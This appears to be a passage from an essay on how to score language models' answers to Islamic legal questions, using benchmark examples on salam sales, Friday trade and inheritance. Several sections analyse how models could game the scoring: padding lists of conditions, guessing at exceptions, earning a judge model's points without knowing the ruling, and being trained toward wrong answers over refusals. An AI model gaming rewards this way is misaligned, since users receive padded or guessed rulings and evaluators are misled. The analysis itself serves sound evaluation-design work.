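| Disliked and forbidden | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Obligatory and permissible | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Recommended and disliked | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Permissible and forbidden | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Obligatory and disliked | 3 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Recommended and forbidden | 3 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Obligatory and forbidden | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

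With equal weights, an answer that calls an obligatory prayer "recommended" loses as much credit as one that calls a recommended prayer "permissible". With the heavier weight on punishment, the first error loses three times as much credit as the second.

The heavier weight also penalizes calling an obligatory act "recommended" more than calling a recommended act "disliked", even though the second answer reverses the advice and discourages a good deed. Some jurists might accept this because only the first mistake can lead to a sin, while others might find it absurd. The weight of three is arbitrary, and a weight of two would penalize both mistakes equally.

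Jurists also disagree about the consequences, as al-Ghazali did about punishment for neglecting an obligation. The four consequences cannot represent blame without punishment. To separate *fard* from *wajib* for Hanafis, the measure would also have to record at least a fifth consequence, whether denying the ruling is unbelief. Scholars from each school would have to fill in their own table before anyone could use it to mark answers for that school.

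Scoring by distance treats an error the same whether it is too lenient or too strict, but the harm often differs. Someone who is told that a forbidden act is permissible may sin, while someone who is told that a permissible act is forbidden gives up something harmless. A fixed extra penalty for lenient errors would be easy to apply but wrong for some questions, because needless strictness can also do serious harm, as the Indonesian vaccine dispute shows.

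The answer "permitted" needs its own rule because it can mean any grade except forbidden. It makes sense to give it no credit when the act is forbidden, and otherwise the average credit of the four grades it might mean. For an obligatory act, that average is 0.63 with either set of weights. Using the average for a forbidden act as well would give 0.38, which is too generous for a wrong answer.

### Which conditions did the answer get right?

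A ruling's conditions form a list, so a marker can measure recall (the share of the reference's conditions that the answer includes) and precision (the share of the answer's conditions that are in the reference). F1 combines the two, as it does for the heirs.

One question in *IslamicLegalBench*, for example, is about the *salam* sale, in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. The model has to list the conditions that Abu Hanifa required a *salam* contract to mention. According to the question, there are exactly eight, but according to the reference answer, he required six. The table compares the reference answer with Llama 4 Maverick's.

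| Condition | In the reference? | In the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of goods | Yes | Yes |
| Variety | Yes | Yes |
| Description | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery date | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of the price | Yes | No |
| Immediate payment of the price | Only as an additional rule | Yes |
| Presence of the price at the time of the contract | No | Yes |
| Ability to deliver the goods | No | Yes |

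Five of the six conditions match, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. The answer has eight items, so precision is 5/8, or 0.63. F1 is 10/14, or about 0.71. The benchmark scored the answer 0 and recorded a hallucination.

The 0 is reasonable because Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false premise of one of the benchmark's trick questions, adding only that the exact list should come from Hanafi sources. But the 0 doesn't show that the answer included five of the six conditions. A marker could record a fail for accepting the premise and a separate score of 0.71 for the conditions.

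The premise also lowers the second result, because a model that knew all six conditions but accepted the number eight would have to add two incorrect ones, and its F1 would be at most 0.86. Precision on a trick question is therefore a weaker measure of a model's knowledge than precision on an ordinary one.

Markers could disagree even about the number of matches. The reference lists six conditions, then adds that the seller must receive the price before the parties separate. The model's sixth item, immediate payment, is nearly the same requirement. If the marker counts the payment rule as a seventh condition, the answer matches six of the seven and F1 rises to 0.80. A marker could also reasonably keep the rule separate, because payment is an act by the buyer rather than a term the contract has to mention, as the six conditions are.

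Other schools count the conditions differently. SeekersGuidance's *What Are the Conditions and Contemporary Applications of a “Salam” Sale?* lists seven from a Shafi'i manual, including immediate payment and the place of delivery. The place of delivery appears in neither the benchmark's reference nor the model's answer. A reviewer would want to check whether the Hanafi manual behind the question also requires it, because if it does, the reference is incomplete and the model's recall falls to 5/7.

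A condition that appears in the answer but not in the reference, such as the ability to deliver the goods, may also be genuine. A fairer marker would list it separately as "not in the reference" until someone had checked for it in the school's other manuals.

### Can long answers collect points?

A model that can't reliably identify the conditions could list every plausible one. Scoring by recall alone would reward this, since extra items can't lower recall. F1 discourages this padding only weakly, even though it also includes precision, which wrong items lower.

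Suppose an answer lists L conditions, the reference lists n, and m of them match. F1 is then 2m/(L + n). If the model adds another condition with probability p of being right, its expected F1 becomes 2(m + p)/(L + n + 1). This is higher than before whenever p is greater than m/(L + n), which is half the current F1. In the *salam* example, the threshold is 5/14, so adding a condition with a 36% chance of being right would raise the expected F1, even though that condition is probably wrong.

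Giving precision more weight raises the threshold. A common variant, F0.5, counts each missing condition a quarter as heavily as each extra one. The answer then scores 0.66, and adding another condition is worthwhile only if it is more than 53% likely to be correct. Whether that is strict enough depends on the harm an invented condition would do, which is small if it sends a buyer to check the contract again but serious if it persuades a couple that their marriage is void.

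In practice, longer answers don't seem to have raised scores much on *SAHM*. Human scholars' fatwas were most often about 50 words long and the models' answers about 300, but the longer answers didn't score proportionally higher. This may be because the judge model could take off points for digressions and errors. The result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model to maximise the score.

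### When a half-right answer is worse than a wrong one

The table compares the parts of five earlier answers about selling goods during the call to Friday prayer. The reference answer has the grade "forbidden", three conditions or exceptions (the seller has to attend the prayer, the second call has begun, and there is no necessity), and the verdict that the sale is valid.

| Model's answer | Grade | Conditions and exceptions (F1) | Validity |
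|---|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden. | 1 | 0 | Not stated |
| It is forbidden for anyone who has to attend the prayer, but travellers may trade. | 1 | 0.50 | Not stated |
| It depends on whether you have to attend the prayer. | Not stated | 0.50 | Not stated |
| It is forbidden, and the sale is void. | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| It is disliked. | 0.75 | 0 | Not stated |

If the full ruling were the reference answer, SimpleQA's grades would sort these five answers into only two groups. Scoring each part separately gives all five different results, and each row shows what the answer is missing.

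Adding the columns into a single number brings back a serious objection to partial credit, which is that it can reward the less safe answer. Al-Nawawi allowed medicines with impure ingredients only if no pure substitute exists. For a patient who could easily buy a pure one, "forbidden" is the safer answer, but "permitted" would earn more points because it matches the grade in the reference.

A scheme can deal with this by marking some conditions as required. An answer that omits or contradicts a required condition scores zero, whatever else it gets right. In the medicine question, the lack of a substitute would be a required condition. *SAHM*'s judge model already flags such omissions, so the benchmark would only have to let that flag override the points.

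Requiring an answer to state certain conditions works best when one or two of them decide the matter. All six conditions of a *salam* contract are necessary for its validity, so requiring all six would make the score all-or-nothing again. For long lists, a better rule may be to require only the conditions that people are likely to miss. Most buyers and sellers would name a price without being told, but they might well leave the delivery date open. This choice, too, needs someone who knows the law and the people who ask about it.

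The separate columns should stay visible even when the total is zero, because they show a developer whether the zero came from a wrong grade or a missing exception. They also let a user choosing between two systems compare how often each one leaves out a required condition.

### Using the score to train a model

Scoring the parts of an answer separately also changes what a model learns if developers use the score as a training reward. If answers are marked only right or wrong and the reference answer is "forbidden", a model does best by leaving out an exception it isn't sure of. If the ruling's grade and the exception are instead worth half a point each, the reward can favor stating the exception. A model that is 90% sure of the grade and 80% sure of the exception would average 0.45 points with "forbidden" and 0.85 with "forbidden, unless...".

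Stating an exception would raise the model's expected score even if the model were only 10% sure of it, because an omitted exception and a wrong one both earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues described this guessing problem for whole answers, and it also occurs in every part of an answer that is scored without a penalty for mistakes.

If an answer must state a ruling's conditions to earn any credit, a model that has learned only the ruling's grade still gets zero, which is also a weakness of right-or-wrong marks in training. A developer could use this strict score to decide whether a model is good enough to release, and use separate scores for the grade and the conditions to train it.

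When a judge model's scores serve as the reward, as they did for Bhatia and colleagues, training tends to reinforce whatever the judge overrates. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same models' fatwas scores up to 2.5 points apart, so at least one of them was overrating or underrating something. Awarding points for clear Arabic adds to the problem, because a model can earn them without knowing the ruling.

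Inheritance cases avoid much of this, since a program can check the heirs and fractions without a judge model. Bouchekif and colleagues plan to try process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not only the final answer, but they have not yet reported results. For the mother who should have received a sixth, such a model could score the choice of heirs as correct and the step that ignored the exception as wrong. Most rulings don't break down into steps as neatly as an inheritance case.

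The scoring also has to account for refusals. *IslamicLegalBench* marks a refusal as −1, an incorrect answer as 0, a partly correct one as 1 and a correct one as 2, although it describes refusing as fairly positive behaviour. The benchmark reports the percentage of answers with each mark, so the negative value doesn't affect its results. But averaging the marks would rate a wrong ruling above "I don't know", and using them as a reward would train a model to prefer the wrong ruling.

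Scoring in parts lets a model leave part of a question unanswered. Suppose each part earns one point if it is right, nothing if the model leaves it open and minus one if it is wrong. Answering a part then raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure, and a heavier penalty would raise that threshold. A model asked about Friday trade could say that selling is forbidden for anyone who has to attend the prayer, but that it doesn't know whether the sale is valid. That answer would score higher than one that wrongly called the sale void, and the user would know which question to take to a scholar.
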